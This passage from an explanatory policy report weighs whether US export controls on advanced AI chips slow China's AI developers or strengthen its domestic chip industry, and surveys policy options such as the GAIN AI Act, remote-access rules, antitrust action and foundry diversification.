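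### Do the controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is scarce and that every chip withheld slows China's AI developers. They can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot's recent difficulties also support their argument.

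Black-market prices also suggest a shortage. According to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) in China at the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) for Blackwell servers, compared with about $489,000 in mid-2025, according to the Financial Times. But the servers may not be identical, memory has become more expensive everywhere, and Beijing's own import limits also raise the price of the H200.

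Allowing sales could add substantially to China's computing power. The nearly 580,000 H200s that BIS approved for China have almost as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei plans to make in 2026. This comparison supports the view in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help China develop better frontier models.

Opponents reply that the controls create a protected market for Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia says its exclusion from China's data centers has helped those companies attract customers and developers, and that these competitors could then challenge it in other countries. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that it would be a disservice to the United States to "concede that market", according to Technopolis News.

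Chinese companies have also found ways around several limits. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the designers of the first controls underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The controls were also supposed to hold Chinese foundries at 14 or 16 nanometers, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more advanced 7-nanometer processor from SMIC. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips to train V4-Pro suggests that the software is improving too.

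The controls surely increased Chinese demand for domestic chips, but China wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and has added to it since. When the United States reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200, China restricted them. American sales probably would not have ended China's drive for self-sufficiency, although China might have been less determined if the United States had never shown that it could cut off supply.

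The cost to Nvidia has also been smaller than many people feared. China provided about 13% of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia has since lost most of its Chinese data center business, but its total revenue doubled in the year to July 2026 and its quarterly research spending rose by 64%. Nvidia made up for the lost sales because other customers wanted more chips than it could supply. If demand weakened elsewhere, losing China would cost Nvidia much more.

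Losing developers may matter more than losing revenue. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular open models. If they design these models for Huawei's chips first, users in other countries will have a reason to buy those chips once Huawei can export them in large numbers. Nvidia warns investors that it could lose sales if developers run open models mainly on its competitors' hardware.

Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls seem to have limited China's computing power so far, mainly because Chinese companies can't make enough memory and advanced dies. Over ten years, they may also leave China with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. People who expect AI to become decisive within a few years will think the delay is worth that risk, while those who expect a long commercial contest will care more about which chips developers learn to use.

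### What governments could do, and the side effects

One proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made sellers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of its annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law. The supply certifications that BIS has required from H200 sellers since January 2026 are a narrower version of the idea. Such priority helps American developers during a shortage, but it doesn't give them another supplier or lower prices. Amazon and Microsoft, which already buy enormous numbers of chips, supported the GAIN AI Act.

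In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its new defense bill and had several proposals to draw on, including the Chip Security Act. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips without basing its authority on the sale or transfer of the hardware. That would close gaps in the November rule, but cloud companies would have to investigate more of their customers. Some of those customers would probably move to providers that don't use American chips once there are enough such providers.

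Competition authorities could challenge Nvidia's dominance more directly. Nvidia says it has received broad requests for information from regulators in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea about its supply allocation, investments and agreements. If regulators found violations, they could forbid contracts that penalize customers for buying rival chips, or limit how Nvidia ties its chips to its networking equipment and software. But they can't create more packaging capacity at TSMC, so rivals might still have few chips to sell.

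A successful American case could also weaken the export controls, because a market with more suppliers would be harder to police. Washington would still have legal authority over the new suppliers' chips if those suppliers were American or used American technology. It would lose more leverage to foreign competitors that did not use American technology.

Governments can also use their own purchases to support rival chips. The US Energy Department's Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers use AMD accelerators, and Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer hosted in France, is due to use them too. In November 2025, the British government offered to spend up to £100 million as an early customer for AI hardware from British companies. Such orders give a new supplier revenue and scientists a reason to adapt their software, but they may also leave researchers with slower or less familiar machines.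 China's rule for state-funded data centers has the same purpose but gives buyers no choice.

Governments, like every large AI developer, are exposed to a stoppage in Taiwan, and new foundries elsewhere would reduce that risk. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona and began making Blackwell wafers there in 2025, but at the time it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona plant would cost between 5% and 20% more than those made in Taiwan. Europe has further to go, since the EU wants a fifth of the world's chip production by 2030 but its auditors expect only 11.7%, and TSMC's German plant will not make the most advanced chips.

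A TSMC plant in Arizona still leaves buyers dependent on TSMC. Intel and Samsung could provide an alternative, and the US government bought about 10% of Intel in August 2025 to support it. The government therefore profits if chip designers choose Intel, while its export control agency, BIS, decides which foundries and designers qualify for easier treatment under the export rules. Switching to either company also requires designers to adapt their chips to its process, which can take more than a year, so they would need to begin well before a crisis.
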